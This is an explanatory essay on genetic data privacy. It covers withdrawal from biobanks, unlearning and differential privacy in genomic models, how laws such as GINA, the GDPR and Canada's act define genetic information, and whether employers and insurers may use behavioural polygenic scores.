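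### One participant withdraws

Suppose a woman who joined UK Biobank in 2008 now decides to leave. She has three options. Under "no further contact", UK Biobank stops writing to her but continues to collect information from her health records. Under "no further access", it also stops collecting information, but researchers can still use what it has already collected. She chooses the strictest option, "no further use", under which the biobank destroys her samples and keeps her information only for audit.

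Researchers then have to delete her data from their files. *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*, UK Biobank's guidance for users of its online platform, tells them to stop analysing or keeping withdrawn participants' data, except where its policy explicitly allows it. An automated process filters the platform's own files, but a researcher who posted a question there, titled *Handling of participant withdrawals in the future*, pointed out that it would not filter files that users had made themselves. Someone has to remember to remove her data from those. Groups that still hold downloaded copies must do the same on their own computers, where UK Biobank cannot check whether they have.

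Her contribution to finished research remains, including in the published schooling score if she was among the UK Biobank participants in that study. Removing her would barely change the weights, so the score reveals almost nothing about her. Her withdrawal therefore protects her privacy reasonably well, but it gives her no say over how others use the score. Companies can still use it in ways she objects to, such as ranking embryos.

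If a researcher trained a neural network on a participant's data, UK Biobank will have received the weights and can share them with other scientists. Its AI guidance does not mention withdrawal or require anyone to retrain a model when a participant leaves.

Newer programmes have similar limits but state them plainly. Our Future Health's *How can I leave the programme?* says the programme will destroy the data and samples of anyone who withdraws fully, apart from what it must keep for purposes such as auditing. The page also says the programme cannot remove them from research that has already started, or from datasets it prepared for release before the person left.

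European law might not give her more. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for scientific research if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The right also covers only personal data, so it would not apply to a model that passed the EDPB's test.

### Unlearning and ordered deletion

Removing one person from a GWAS is simple in principle, because its results come from sums over all the participants. A researcher who still has the data can subtract that person's contribution and recalculate. A neural network has no such sum to subtract from, and each small adjustment to its weights during training depends on all the earlier ones, so the person's influence spreads through the whole network.

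Computer scientists call the attempt to remove it "unlearning". The only sure method is to retrain the model without her data, which may take little computation for a small network but takes a great deal for one with billions of weights. Developers can reduce the computation by dividing the data into parts in advance and training a separate model on each. When someone withdraws, they retrain only the model that used her data, though the models' combined predictions may be less accurate than those of a single model trained on all the data. Other methods adjust the finished weights until the model behaves as if it had never used her data. These are quicker but much harder to verify, because a model may fail to return a sequence while its weights still hold information about it, as the DNABERT-2 result shows.

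If the woman's brother is also in the training data, about half of the variable part of her genome remains there after her own file is removed. Perfect unlearning would remove what the model learned from her file, but the model could still reveal some things about her from his.

Regulators sometimes order a company to delete a whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition models trained on users' photos without proper consent. In 2022 a federal court order required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. Neither case involved DNA. In its case against the testing company 1Health.io, the FTC ordered the company to destroy old DNA samples but did not order it to destroy any models.

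Deletion orders remove the profit from unlawful training, which a small fine does not. They work best while the company has the only copy of the model. The weights of a polygenic score fit in an ordinary file, so no regulator could recall them once they were published. Deletion orders also do not help someone who gave valid consent and later changed her mind, because the company trained the model lawfully.

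### Training that reveals less

Since it is so hard to remove people from a finished model, some researchers try to limit what the model can retain in the first place. Differential privacy does this by adding random noise during training. It guarantees that the result would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing:

P(result with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her data)

The same limit applies with the two probabilities swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy and requires more noise. At ε = 1, one probability can be at most 2.7 times the other. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the woman was in the data could become at most 73% sure after studying the model. The usual method for neural networks also caps how far any one record can shift the weights and allows a very small chance that the guarantee fails.

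Belfiore and colleagues trained their smaller network with differential privacy at ε = 1 and found that membership inference generally became less successful, though it still worked to some extent. The quality of the synthetic profiles improved, perhaps because the added noise stopped the network from fitting quirks in a small dataset. That improvement is unlikely to be typical. Nemecek and colleagues cite an earlier study of models that predict traits from DNA, in which differential privacy protected participants but measurably reduced accuracy.

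The loss of accuracy is probably greatest for rare variants. Noise that hides one person among half a million has little effect on the results for a common variant, but it can obscure those for a variant that only 57 people carry. It would also reduce accuracy more for populations with few people in the data, for whom polygenic scores are already least accurate.

The guarantee is also weaker for DNA than it looks because it treats each person's record as independent, and relatives' records are not. Nemecek and colleagues cite work showing that family ties can erode the protection. The data an attacker already has also matters. *Quantifying Membership Inference Risks in Genomic Data Sharing* (Ghasemian, Gerido and Ayday, 2026) measured how often an attack on real human data identified participants while wrongly flagging 5% of non-participants. The difference between the study's participants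 and the people in public databases affected the attack's success more than the amount of noise did. Participants from groups that are scarce in public databases may therefore be easier to detect. However, some of this success may come from telling one population from another, which Mao and colleagues note can make membership inference look more effective than it is. Ghasemian and colleagues suggest measuring the risk for each dataset before releasing it, instead of relying on a standard amount of noise.

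Federated training addresses a different problem, the need to hand over DNA files. Each hospital or biobank trains the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them. Researchers have tried this with data from UK Biobank and the 1000 Genomes Project. It would have left no DNA files to download and sell on Xianyu. It could also help scientists combine data from countries that restrict exports of genetic data, if those countries' governments accept that weight changes are not genetic data.

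The drawbacks of federated training are mostly practical. Every site needs computing power and staff, and all sites must record traits and variants in the same way. If the sites serve different populations, the combined model may work poorly for some of them. Federated training also does not prevent memorisation, because the finished model is still trained on every participant's data, and the weight changes sent to the server can leak information. Developers can add differential privacy to address this, but it makes the model less accurate.

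## Whether a predicted trait counts as protected genetic information

A model can reveal nothing about the people it was trained on and still make predictions about someone else. How well genetic privacy and discrimination laws protect that person depends largely on how the laws define genetic information.

Suppose a woman bought an ancestry test in 2015 and kept the file, which lists her variants at about 600,000 places in the genome. In 2026 a company obtains the file and uses published weights to calculate her genetic score for risk tolerance, which is well above average. Callier and Prince give a similar example of a life insurer that charges higher premiums to applicants with a genetic tendency to take risks. They add that researchers have linked the score to speeding, so car insurers might want it too.

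The case is difficult because nobody took a new sample or ran a new laboratory test, and because a liking for risk is not a disease. Each law binds only certain organisations, which is a separate issue from whether the score counts as genetic information.

### American definitions

GINA, as set out in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, defines genetic information as information about a person's genetic tests, relatives' genetic tests, or diseases that have appeared in relatives. A genetic test is any analysis of human DNA, or of related material such as RNA and proteins, that "detects genotypes, mutations, or chromosomal changes". A genotype is the pair of DNA letters a person has at a particular variant.

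The definition of a genetic test does not mention disease. The laboratory that analysed the woman's saliva in 2015 detected her genotypes, so it carried out a genetic test. A score calculated from the results is information about that test, even if running software on the data file is not itself a test.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces GINA's employment rules, also reads the definition broadly. Its regulations (*Definitions specific to GINA*, eCFR) list DNA tests for ancestry and paternity as genetic tests, though neither concerns disease. They also list tests for a genetic predisposition to alcoholism or drug use, which come close to predicting behaviour.

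In *Lowe v. Atlas Logistics* (2015), a warehouse operator in Georgia had taken cheek swabs from two employees to find out who was leaving faeces around the building. The tests cleared both men, and they sued. The company argued that the results were not genetic information because they did not reveal anyone's risk of disease. A federal district court rejected this argument, relying on the plain words of the statute. The decision does not bind other courts, but the same reasoning would cover a score for risk tolerance.

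The score is probably genetic information under GINA, although a judge could conclude that Congress never meant to regulate predictions of personality. The EEOC's *Regulations Under the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008* (Federal Register, 2010) supports that narrower reading, because it describes tests for the risk of "a specific disease or disorder" and the public's fear of losing jobs or health cover because of them. But in its findings, Congress also condemned sterilisation laws that aimed to correct "apparent genetic traits or tendencies", a phrase that covers more than disease. And in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that clear statutory words apply even to situations that Congress did not foresee.

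State insurance laws are less helpful. Callier and Prince point out that some of them define genetic information as variants associated with disease, so a risk-tolerance score may fall outside them. Florida's statute, for example, is one of the strictest bans on insurers' use of genetic information, and it covers testing for variants believed to cause "a disease, disorder, or syndrome", or associated with a statistically higher risk of one.

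The woman could argue that her score uses thousands of variants and that some of them are also linked to addiction or other disorders. The insurer would reply that it was not testing for those. It probably has the better argument, because the definition refers to testing "to determine" whether disease variants are present. On that reading, Florida would forbid a life insurer to use her genetic risk of breast cancer but allow it to charge her more because her genes predict that she is adventurous.

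A disease-based definition is also easy to get around. An insurer that could not use a genetic score for depression might buy one for low wellbeing, which would draw on many of the same variants. California's civil rights law avoids this problem by copying GINA's definition.

### The GDPR, Canada and the Oviedo Convention

Article 4(13) of the GDPR defines genetic data in the same way in the EU and the UK. The British text, *General provisions*, defines it as personal data about inherited or acquired genetic characteristics that gives "unique information about the physiology or the health" of a person and results "in particular" from analysing a biological sample. Genetic data is one of the GDPR's special categories, which organisations may not use unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

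The woman's DNA file is genetic data, and nobody can calculate the score without it. The company that calculates the score therefore needs an exception, whether or not the score itself counts as genetic data. But if the company sells an insurer only her name and score, the insurer may not be handling genetic data.

Several commentators read the definition broadly. The PHG Foundation's *GDPR and genomic data report* (2020) notes that the definition covers physiology as well as health, and can include results from RNA or an ordinary blood test. Thomas Helbing's *Genetic Data (Article 4(13) GDPR)*, a legal commentary, counts inferences about eye colour, skin colour and geographic origin as genetic data. If eye colour counts as physiology, a behavioural tendency that arises partly in the brain might too.

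The strongest argument against this is that the next paragraph of the same article defines biometric data as relating to "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics". Lawmakers evidently thought behaviour was different from physiology, and they left it out of the definition of genetic data.

Johan Ordish and Alison Hall called the boundaries of genetic data and health data "particularly indistinct" in *What specific protections apply to health-related genetic or biometric data* (2018), a briefing for GA4GH, an international alliance of genomics organisations. Those boundaries are still particularly indistinct for behavioural scores.

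Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 applies to anyone who provides goods or services or enters into contracts, including insurers. It defines a genetic test as a test that analyses DNA, RNA or chromosomes "for purposes such as the prediction of disease or vertical ...", or for monitoring, diagnosis or prognosis. Vertical transmission means passing a condition from parent to child.

A risk-tolerance score probably falls outside the Act, although it is a prediction and the words "such as" show that the list of purposes is not complete. Every purpose on the list is medical, and courts usually interpret a general phrase in light of the examples that follow it. Breaking the Act is also a crime, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison, and judges tend to resolve real doubts about criminal statutes in favour of the accused.

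The Oviedo Convention is a 1997 Council of Europe treaty on human rights and biomedicine. Article 11 prohibits discrimination against people on grounds of their "genetic heritage", which easily covers inherited variants linked to risk-taking. Article 12 covers only tests that predict genetic disease, and allows them only for health purposes or health research. A state could therefore comply with Article 12 and still let employers test for personality, though Article 11 would limit how employers used the results.

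The treaty binds states rather than companies, so the woman would normally need a national law implementing it. Neither the UK nor Germany has signed it. An insurer would also argue that charging more for a higher statistical risk is ordinary pricing, not discrimination.

| Law | Deciding words | Limited to disease? | Does the risk-tolerance score count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GINA (US) | "detects genotypes, mutations, or chromosomal changes" | No | Probably |
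| Florida insurance law | "a disease, disorder, or syndrome" | Yes | Probably not |
| GDPR, Article 4(13) | "the physiology or the health" | No, but behaviour is not mentioned | The DNA file does; the score alone is uncertain |
| Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act | "for purposes such as the prediction of disease" | Probably | Probably not |
| Oviedo Convention, Article 11 | "genetic heritage" | No | Probably, but the treaty binds only states |
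| Oviedo Convention, Article 12 | tests "predictive of genetic diseases" | Yes | No |

### The British regulator's view

The ICO became less certain about polygenic scores between 2023 and 2024. Its 2023 report on emerging technologies stated flatly that genomic data is special category information. The report called the predictive power of behavioural scores "even more contested" than that of medical ones, and gave the example of a fictional ten-year-old athlete, Nadia. Her parents give her genome to a firm that plans her training. Five years later, without being asked, the firm tells them that she is a risk taker with a raised risk of depression, and they worry that an elite training programme will ask about these predictions.

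In its longer report of November 2024, the ICO treated genomic data as special category information for the purposes of discussion, but described polygenic scores as possible "second order data", meaning data worked out from other data. It doubted whether such inferences would always count as genetic data, and said they might instead be health data or ordinary personal data. It warned that genomic information used outside medicine may lose special category status and the stronger legal safeguards that come with it. The ICO stressed that the report was not guidance, so companies and courts do not have to follow it.

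In one of the ICO's scenarios, which is close to the test case, insurers extend genetic scoring from disease to risky sports, drinking, smoking and sexual behaviour. The ICO thought much of this information was likely to be special category data. That seems right for sexual behaviour, since the GDPR's list of special categories includes data about a person's sex life, and for drinking and smoking, which are closely tied to health. A general score for risk tolerance is harder to classify, even though an insurer would want it for much the same reasons.

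The classification affects what an insurer must do. According to the ICO, most of the exceptions for special category data serve public purposes, so a company acting purely for profit would probably need explicit consent. The ICO questioned whether consent would work if customers who refused had to pay much more. For ordinary personal data, the insurer could rely on its legitimate interests. The difference has grown since 2025, when Parliament relaxed the limits on fully automated decisions but kept stricter ones for special category data.

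The right to correct inaccurate data would not help the woman much either. In UK law, data is inaccurate if it is "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". Even if she is in fact very cautious, the insurer could reply that it had added up the variants correctly and had claimed only a probability. If an underwriter then wrote "high-risk applicant" on her file, she could dispute that opinion, but the note would still be an accurate record of what the underwriter thought.

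### Sensitive facts from ordinary data

The status of the score is one example of a wider problem with inferences. Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, argues that AI has made this problem unmanageable. *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026) retells the story of Target, an American chain that identified pregnant customers from purchases that were not sensitive when they were made, such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins.

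Solove objects that, under current privacy law, people agree to the collection of the data described in a privacy notice, but not to what a company later infers from it. He also objects that many laws give extra protection only to listed types of sensitive data, although companies can now infer much of this information from data that isn't listed. Companies can easily evade a law that ignores such inferences, but covering them may require the law to treat almost all data as sensitive. In *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, Solow-Niederman (2022) makes the related point that people cannot anticipate which of their data needs protecting.

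The evidence on what AI can infer is more mixed than Solove's argument suggests. Solove cites research that used Facebook likes to identify people's race with 95% accuracy and their political party with 85%, but drug use with only 65%. The 65% is the chance of picking out the drug user from a random pair of one user and one non-user. The best genetic scores for schooling are about as accurate at predicting which of two strangers has more schooling. A company that acted on such inferences would often be wrong about people, which is a different harm from exposing a secret.

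Solove's first objection fits the woman with the ancestry file well, because researchers published the risk-tolerance score in 2019, four years after she bought her test. The second fits less well because Target inferred a sensitive fact from innocuous data, whereas her DNA was sensitive from the start and her score may have less protection than the file it came from.

The EU's Court of Justice has chosen to count inferences, and has extended the principle step by step.

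- In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had written on her website that a colleague had hurt her foot and was working part-time. The court held that this was health data and that the term should be read widely.
- In *OT* (2022), a Lithuanian anti-corruption law required officials to publish their partners' names. The court held that a name which indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation is special category data.
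- In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), which concerned data on visits to websites and apps, the court held that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it.
- In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), customers had ordered non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The court held that the orders were health data even though the medicines might have been for someone else, because a certain degree of probability was enough.

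The last two rulings matter most for polygenic scores, because a company could not avoid the rules by admitting that a score is often wrong. They also apply to any score for a trait on the GDPR's list, which includes religious belief and sexual orientation. Researchers have built scores for religious behaviour and same-sex sexual behaviour. Callier and Prince ask how an American state that bans religious discrimination but not genetic discrimination would treat a DNA test that predicts churchgoing. In the EU, there is a good argument that the result of such a test is special category data.

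The court has not decided how strong an inference must be to count. A score that explained 3% of the variation in churchgoing would identify the more frequent churchgoer of two strangers only about 56% of the time. Risk tolerance, by contrast, is not on the list. However broadly the court reads the list, a prediction of personality counts only if it also reveals something on it.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR's definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organisation that had no realistic means of identifying the person. This would not help the woman's insurer, which knows her name. An earlier leaked draft would have limited the extra protection for health, beliefs and sexual orientation to data that reveals them directly, reversing much of the case law. The Commission dropped that limit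 before publishing its proposal, which leaves the definition of genetic data unchanged. In the UK, a 2025 law lets ministers add new special categories by regulation, so they could add behavioural genetic predictions without a new Act of Parliament.

American states vary more. Experts warn that inferences often fall outside state deletion rights and definitions of sensitive data, according to StateScoop, a news site on state technology policy. But Colorado law recognises "sensitive data inferences", such as someone's religion inferred from a visit to a mosque, and companies must generally delete these within hours, according to IAPP's *Privacy by proxy*. California's consumer privacy law also counts inferences as personal information if a company uses them to build a profile of someone's "predispositions, behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". This list closely matches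 what behavioural genetic scores try to predict, though Californian lawmakers were thinking of online profiling.

### Genetic traits guessed without DNA

Software can also infer a genetic trait without any DNA. Some inherited syndromes affect the shape of the face, and doctors use image-recognition software to help diagnose them. Gurovich and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying facial phenotypes of genetic disorders using deep learning*, tested one such system, DeepGestalt, on 502 photographs of patients. Its ten best guesses included the correct syndrome 91% of the time. All of these patients had a syndrome, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would screen job applicants, most of whom have none. The team still warned that employers could use facial images to discriminate, since photographs are much easier to obtain than DNA.

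GINA mostly does not cover guesses that software makes from a photograph. A photograph is not an analysis of DNA, RNA, chromosomes, proteins or metabolites, so they are not the results of a genetic test. If the applicant has visible signs of a syndrome, disability law is more likely to help. Under the EEOC's regulations, information about race or ethnicity is likewise genetic information if it comes from a genetic test, but not if it comes from another source, such as a surname or a face. Other laws forbid racial discrimination wherever the information comes from.

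Family history is an exception, because GINA protects information about relatives' diseases without requiring a test. If an employer's software inferred from online posts that an applicant's father had Huntington's disease, that would be genetic information about the applicant. GINA also covers relatives' test results, so a score calculated from the woman's file is protected information about her brother too. The GDPR is weaker here. According to the PHG Foundation, it covers genetic information shared within a family only if someone can relate it to one specific person, although the foundation advises organisations to be very cautious about assuming that they cannot.

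The GDPR is broader for guesses about the person themselves. It defines genetic data as coming "in particular" from a biological sample, which implies that it can come from other sources, and the ICO notes that the GDPR's recitals extend the term to any analysis that yields equivalent information. A syndrome inferred from a face would also be health data under the Court of Justice's rulings, even if the inference was wrong.

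This breadth can lead to strange results. Many adults cannot digest lactose, mainly because of the variants they inherited near a single gene. A supermarket that records who buys lactose-free milk could therefore infer a genetic characteristic that affects physiology. Article 4(13) does not clearly exclude this inference, though few people would call a shopping list genetic data. Solove describes this kind of difficulty. Laws in Florida and Canada avoid it by applying only where there has been a genetic test, so they do not cover an insurer that guesses someone's genetic condition from a photograph.

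### Whether a biometric template is still biometric data

American states are debating a similar question about faces and fingerprints. A face-recognition system usually converts each image into a template, a set of numbers based on the distances and ratios between points on the face. High-end systems use up to 1,000 vectors, according to *Biometrics and Public Policy* (2025), a training course from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. A fingerprint template records the type, size and direction of small features in the ridges.

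Some legislators want to exempt numbers derived from biometrics from privacy law. An Illinois bill would exempt time clocks and locks from the state's biometric privacy law if they convert a person's biometrics into "a mathematical representation" (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). The law firm BCLP's *US biometric laws and pending legislation tracker* lists two Illinois bills from 2025 that would have removed such data from the definition of a biometric identifier. In September 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *It’s Just Math* reported that legislatures across the country were considering a new exemption and reopening the debate about what counts as biometric data.

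Other definitions of biometric data do cover data derived from a face. Colorado's definition, quoted in Baker Donelson's *Global Biometrics Laws Chart*, expressly includes a "facial template". StateScoop reports that the Federal Trade Commission counts data extracted from a photograph of a face as biometric.

A face template exists to recognise a particular person, so the fact that a thief would get a string of numbers and not a picture of a face is a weak reason to exempt it. DNA embeddings also looked like meaningless numbers but still identified people.

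A polygenic score is a single number that thousands of people share, so it cannot identify anyone by itself. A law written to stop identification could reasonably exempt it. But an insurer that holds a customer's score already knows who she is, and the risk to her is a higher premium. If legislators accepted that data from the body loses legal protection once it is converted into numbers, companies could make the same argument about every polygenic score, including those for disease.

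## Employers and insurers

If a genetic score for risk tolerance counts as genetic information under GINA, an American employer cannot legally use it to choose staff. A life insurer may still be able to use it to set premiums, because GINA applies only to employment and health insurance.

### GINA's rules for employers

GINA's first title bars health insurers from refusing cover or raising premiums because of genetic information, and generally from asking customers to take a genetic test. The departments of Health and Human Services, Labor and the Treasury administer these rules, according to the Federal Register. The second title covers private employers with at least 15 employees, government employers, employment agencies, trade unions and some training programmes. The EEOC is its main enforcer.

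The employment rules, set out in the U.S. Code's *Prohibiting Employment Discrimination on the Basis of Genetic Information* (2011), contain two main bans. Employers may not use genetic information when they hire, dismiss, pay or classify workers. They also may not request, require or buy genetic information about workers, applicants or their relatives, even if they never act on it. The ban on obtaining information has six exceptions:

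- The employer learns a family's medical history by accident.
- The employer offers health or genetic services, for example in a wellness programme. The worker must agree in writing, and the employer may see only group results.
- The employer needs family medical history to approve leave to care for a sick relative.
- The employer buys publicly available documents, such as newspapers, that include family medical history. Medical databases and court records do not qualify.
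- The employer monitors whether toxic substances at work are damaging workers' DNA, under strict conditions.
- A forensic laboratory checks its own staff's DNA to detect contaminated samples.

Even when an exception applies, the U.S. Code forbids the employer to discriminate on the basis of what it has learned.

The exception for accidents is narrow. Employers may sometimes ask for a worker's medical records, and a doctor might include genetic results. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), this generally counts as an accident only if the employer told the worker or the doctor not to send genetic results. The rule will matter more if polygenic scores become a routine part of medical records.

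GINA also rules out claims of "disparate impact", which other discrimination laws allow. These claims let workers challenge a practice that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage, without proving that the employer intended to discriminate. Because GINA excludes them, an employer could use a personality questionnaire even if people with certain genetic variants tended to do badly on it.

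### Hiring on a behavioural score

Suppose a haulage company with 200 employees wants cautious drivers, so it ranks applicants by their genetic scores for risk tolerance. It probably breaks GINA however it gets the scores. GINA bars employers from requesting or buying genetic information, so the company could not ask applicants for saliva or an old ancestry test file, or pay a data broker for the scores. Even if an applicant volunteered a score, the company could not base its decision on it. It could not get individual scores through a wellness programme either, because it would see only group results.

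An applicant's consent would not make the request lawful. In the Georgia warehouse case, the two workers and their employer disagreed about whether the men had given their cheek swabs voluntarily. In *Lowe v. Atlas Logistics Group Retail Services (Atlanta), LLC* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia held that their consent did not matter, because the employer had broken the law by asking for the swabs.

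The same ruling supports applying GINA to behavioural scores, because the court refused to limit the law to disease tests. It pointed to GINA's exception for forensic laboratories, which use DNA only to identify people. Congress would have had no reason to exempt these laboratories if GINA covered only disease tests.

It is not certain that GINA covers behavioural predictions. Park, Baruch and Cohen (2026), in *Polygenic disease risk scoring and genetic non-discrimination*, quote a reading of the law under which genetic information must "be predictive or communicate actual medical risk". A score for risk tolerance is predictive, so it should qualify as genetic information, but a judge who focused on medical risk might exclude it.

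The company might also buy a "driver suitability" score that combines DNA with driving records. Park and colleagues consider disease scores that include factors such as diet and smoking, and argue that genetic information stays protected when combined with other data. Their argument is convincing if the score relies heavily on DNA. If DNA made little difference to the score, the company could say that it would have rejected the applicant anyway. The applicant would then do better to sue over the purchase of the genetic information, since that claim does not depend on why the company rejected them.

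### How often workers use GINA

A worker who suspects a violation first files a charge with the EEOC, which can try to settle the matter, sue the employer or close the case. If it closes the case, the worker can still sue. The EEOC dismissed the two warehouse workers' charges after four weeks, and they sued. A jury awarded them $475,000 for emotional distress and $1.75 million in punitive damages, according to Mintz's *Jury Hits Employer With $2.2 Million Verdict For GINA Violations* (2015). They could not collect the full amount because GINA uses the same caps on damages as other federal job-discrimination law, at most $300,000 per person.

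Few workers file such charges. The EEOC's *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* (2021) records between 206 and 238 a year from 2016 to 2019. The number rose to 440 in 2020, still only 0.65% of all charges. The agency closed 263 GINA charges that year and found no reasonable cause in 54% of them. Another 31% ended in a settlement, some other result in the worker's favour, or a finding that the complaint had merit. Many charges may not involve a DNA test, because GINA also protects family medical history.

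Lawsuits are rarer still. Only eight of the 1,261 discrimination and settlement-enforcement suits that the EEOC filed from 2016 to 2025 included a GINA claim, according to its *Office of General Counsel Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report*. Areheart and Roberts's *GINA, Big Data, and the Future of Employee Privacy* found 48 separate cases in GINA's first decade in the federal courts, including suits by workers, according to a review on the legal website Jotwell. Bloomberg Law's *Genetic Bias Law Has Worked Perfectly, or Maybe Not at All* (2020) reports that nobody had won a case over an employer's discriminatory use of genetic information. The warehouse workers won because their employer had asked for their DNA, not because it had treated them worse over the results.

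These low numbers could mean that GINA deters employers, that few employers want genetic information, or that workers don't find out when employers use it. Secrecy is a particular problem with behavioural scores, because a rejected driver would probably never learn that the company had ranked applicants by DNA. The ban on obtaining genetic information is easier to enforce than the ban on using it, since applicants usually notice when they are asked for a saliva sample. This supports Areheart and Roberts' view that GINA's real value is as a privacy law for employees. But applicants would not notice if the company bought their scores from a data broker.

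### Workers with high disease scores

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) might protect some workers whom GINA does not. Park and colleagues apply both laws to three hypothetical workers, each with a high polygenic score for a disease.

Alicia works in a chemical factory and has no symptoms, but her score shows a raised risk of pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. Her employer finds out and fires her. GINA probably protects her. The ADA might too, because it covers people whom an employer wrongly regards as disabled.

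Barry, a construction worker, has a high genetic risk score for heart disease and asks for less stressful duties. His employer keeps him on but refuses to change his work. GINA gives workers no right to such changes. The ADA does, but only for people who have a disability or a record of one, and Barry is healthy. Showing that his employer regards him as disabled would not help, because the ADA gives no right to changes at work to people who are only regarded as disabled.

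Charlie also works in a chemical factory. He is sometimes slightly short of breath and has a high score for pulmonary fibrosis. He tells his employer about the score to support a request for less exposure to chemicals, and the employer soon fires him, citing poor performance. GINA does not protect workers from decisions based on a disease that has already appeared, and the ADA generally covers only conditions that substantially limit a major life activity. Charlie may fall outside both laws if his breathlessness counts as a sign that the disease has appeared but is too mild to meet the ADA's test. He could still win under GINA if he proved that his employer acted on the score.

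Workers like Barry and Charlie therefore have a reason to hide their scores. Revealing a score gives them no right to safer work and gives their employer a reason to get rid of them. This undermines one of the main benefits of disease scores, that people can act early to reduce their risk.

Even Alicia's claim under the ADA is uncertain. In 1995 the EEOC advised that the law covered people whom employers treated as disabled because of their genes. Since then, several federal appeals courts have held that the law does not apply when an employer merely fears a future illness. In *Darby v. Childvine*, one of those courts wrote that a mutation which "merely predisposes" someone to a disease is not itself a disability. The Supreme Court has not decided the question, but in *Bragdon v. Abbott* (1998) it held that a woman with HIV but no symptoms was disabled because the infection limited her ability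 to have children safely. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that under this argument, taken to its extreme, everyone with a genetic marker for a serious disease would be disabled.

### When the score concerns behaviour

The ADA offers even less help to a driver with a high score for risk tolerance. Risk tolerance is not an impairment, and the EEOC's guidance on the ADA does not count common personality traits, such as poor judgment or a quick temper, as impairments. A score for depression would be closer to Alicia's case, because depression can be a disability. For most personality scores, GINA is the main federal protection.

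Race discrimination law might still help some applicants. Polygenic scores transfer poorly between ancestry groups, so a company that ranked all its applicants on one scale could put some racial groups at a disadvantage. Unlike GINA, federal law on race discrimination allows disparate-impact claims.

Employers can also observe behaviour directly. GINA lets the haulage company reject a driver who has three speeding convictions, but not one whose DNA merely predicts them. An employer with an applicant's ten-year driving record would learn little from a genetic score, so employers would be most tempted to use one for young applicants, who have hardly any record.

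### How a life insurer might price the score

Insurers set prices in two main ways. Under community rating, common in health insurance, everyone pays the same premium. Under risk rating, usual for life, disability and long-term care insurance, customers pay according to their own expected claims. Disability insurance replaces income when someone cannot work, and long-term care insurance pays for help with daily life, often in old age. In the United States, protections for genetic data in life, disability and long-term care insurance depend on state law.

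The woman from the previous section, whose old ancestry file gives her a high score for risk tolerance, now applies for life insurance. Callier and Prince say such scores explain under 3% of the variance in most social traits. If that holds for risk tolerance, her score's correlation with the trait is below about 0.17. Suppose her score is two standard deviations above average. She would be expected to be at most 0.35 standard deviations more willing to take risks than the average person. If each standard deviation of risk tolerance raised the yearly chance of death by 10%, hers would be at most about 3.5% higher, which would justify adding up to $21 to a yearly premium of $600.

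The 10% is an assumption, but even if the true figure were twice as high, the fair surcharge would be about $42. The insurer could learn more by asking about driving convictions, drinking and dangerous hobbies, and her answers would already cover most of what her DNA adds. The sociologist Conley (2019) describes how car insurers' websites asked a 19-year-old for his university subject, grades and fraternity membership. Companies evidently find such facts useful, and they can collect them much more cheaply than DNA.

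Small differences add up across many customers, and Conley expects polygenic scores to save insurers millions of dollars. Insurers may be more interested in scores for schooling than for risk tolerance, because education is one of the best predictors of health. But insurers can also ask applicants how long they stayed in school.

Disease scores are a more serious prospect. *Future implications of polygenic risk scores for life insurance underwriting* (Yanes, Tiller and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that combined scores for 27 common conditions in older people. The tenth of participants with the highest combined scores had a median lifespan 2.6 years shorter. However, earlier research suggests that much of the risk these scores capture shows up in what doctors already measure in middle age.

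Yanes and colleagues also doubt that insurers would interpret polygenic scores correctly. Some insurers have misread much simpler single-gene results, or ignored steps that customers had taken to reduce their risk. A polygenic score can also change when researchers improve its weights, but a life insurance customer may keep paying a premium based on the old score for decades.

### Rules in five countries

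In most American states, the insurer could probably charge the woman more. According to Yanes and colleagues, most states that regulate life insurers' use of genetic information require the customer's informed consent or an actuarial justification, rather than banning it. In Massachusetts and New Mexico, where the use must be actuarially sound, the insurer might be able to defend a $21 surcharge, but a $200 one would be very hard to justify. Florida's ban is based on disease and probably does not cover her score. It protects people with a high genetic risk of cancer better than the Massachusetts rule does, but may protect people with unwelcome personality scores less.

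The UK relies on a voluntary code between the government and the Association of British Insurers, whose members agree not to make customers take genetic tests. As of March 2024, members could ask for the result of a predictive test only for Huntington's disease, and only for large policies, such as life cover above £500,000. A genetic score for risk tolerance is not on the approved list, so a member that asked for one would probably break the code, though it might argue that the code covers only medical predictions.

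An article in BioNews on the Ada Lovelace Institute and Nuffield Council project argues that Parliament should make the code law. Insurers face no legal penalty for breaking it, and the government has said that it could relax the restrictions if the industry had good reason to use genetic predictions. The article also warns that if private health insurers attracted people at low genetic risk with cheap policies, the NHS would be left with patients who needed more care on average. This could happen if the code were weakened, but for now the code bars members from using predictive results in health insurance. The article wrongly suggests that the United States has banned insurers in general from using genetic results, when the federal ban covers only health insurance.

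Canada's law is much tougher. It forbids companies from requiring anyone to take a genetic test, or disclose the results of one, as a condition of a contract, whatever the size of the policy. Yanes and colleagues think its definition of a genetic test is probably broad enough to cover polygenic scores. That is reasonable for scores that predict disease, but the definition's medical examples make it a poor fit for scores that predict risk tolerance.

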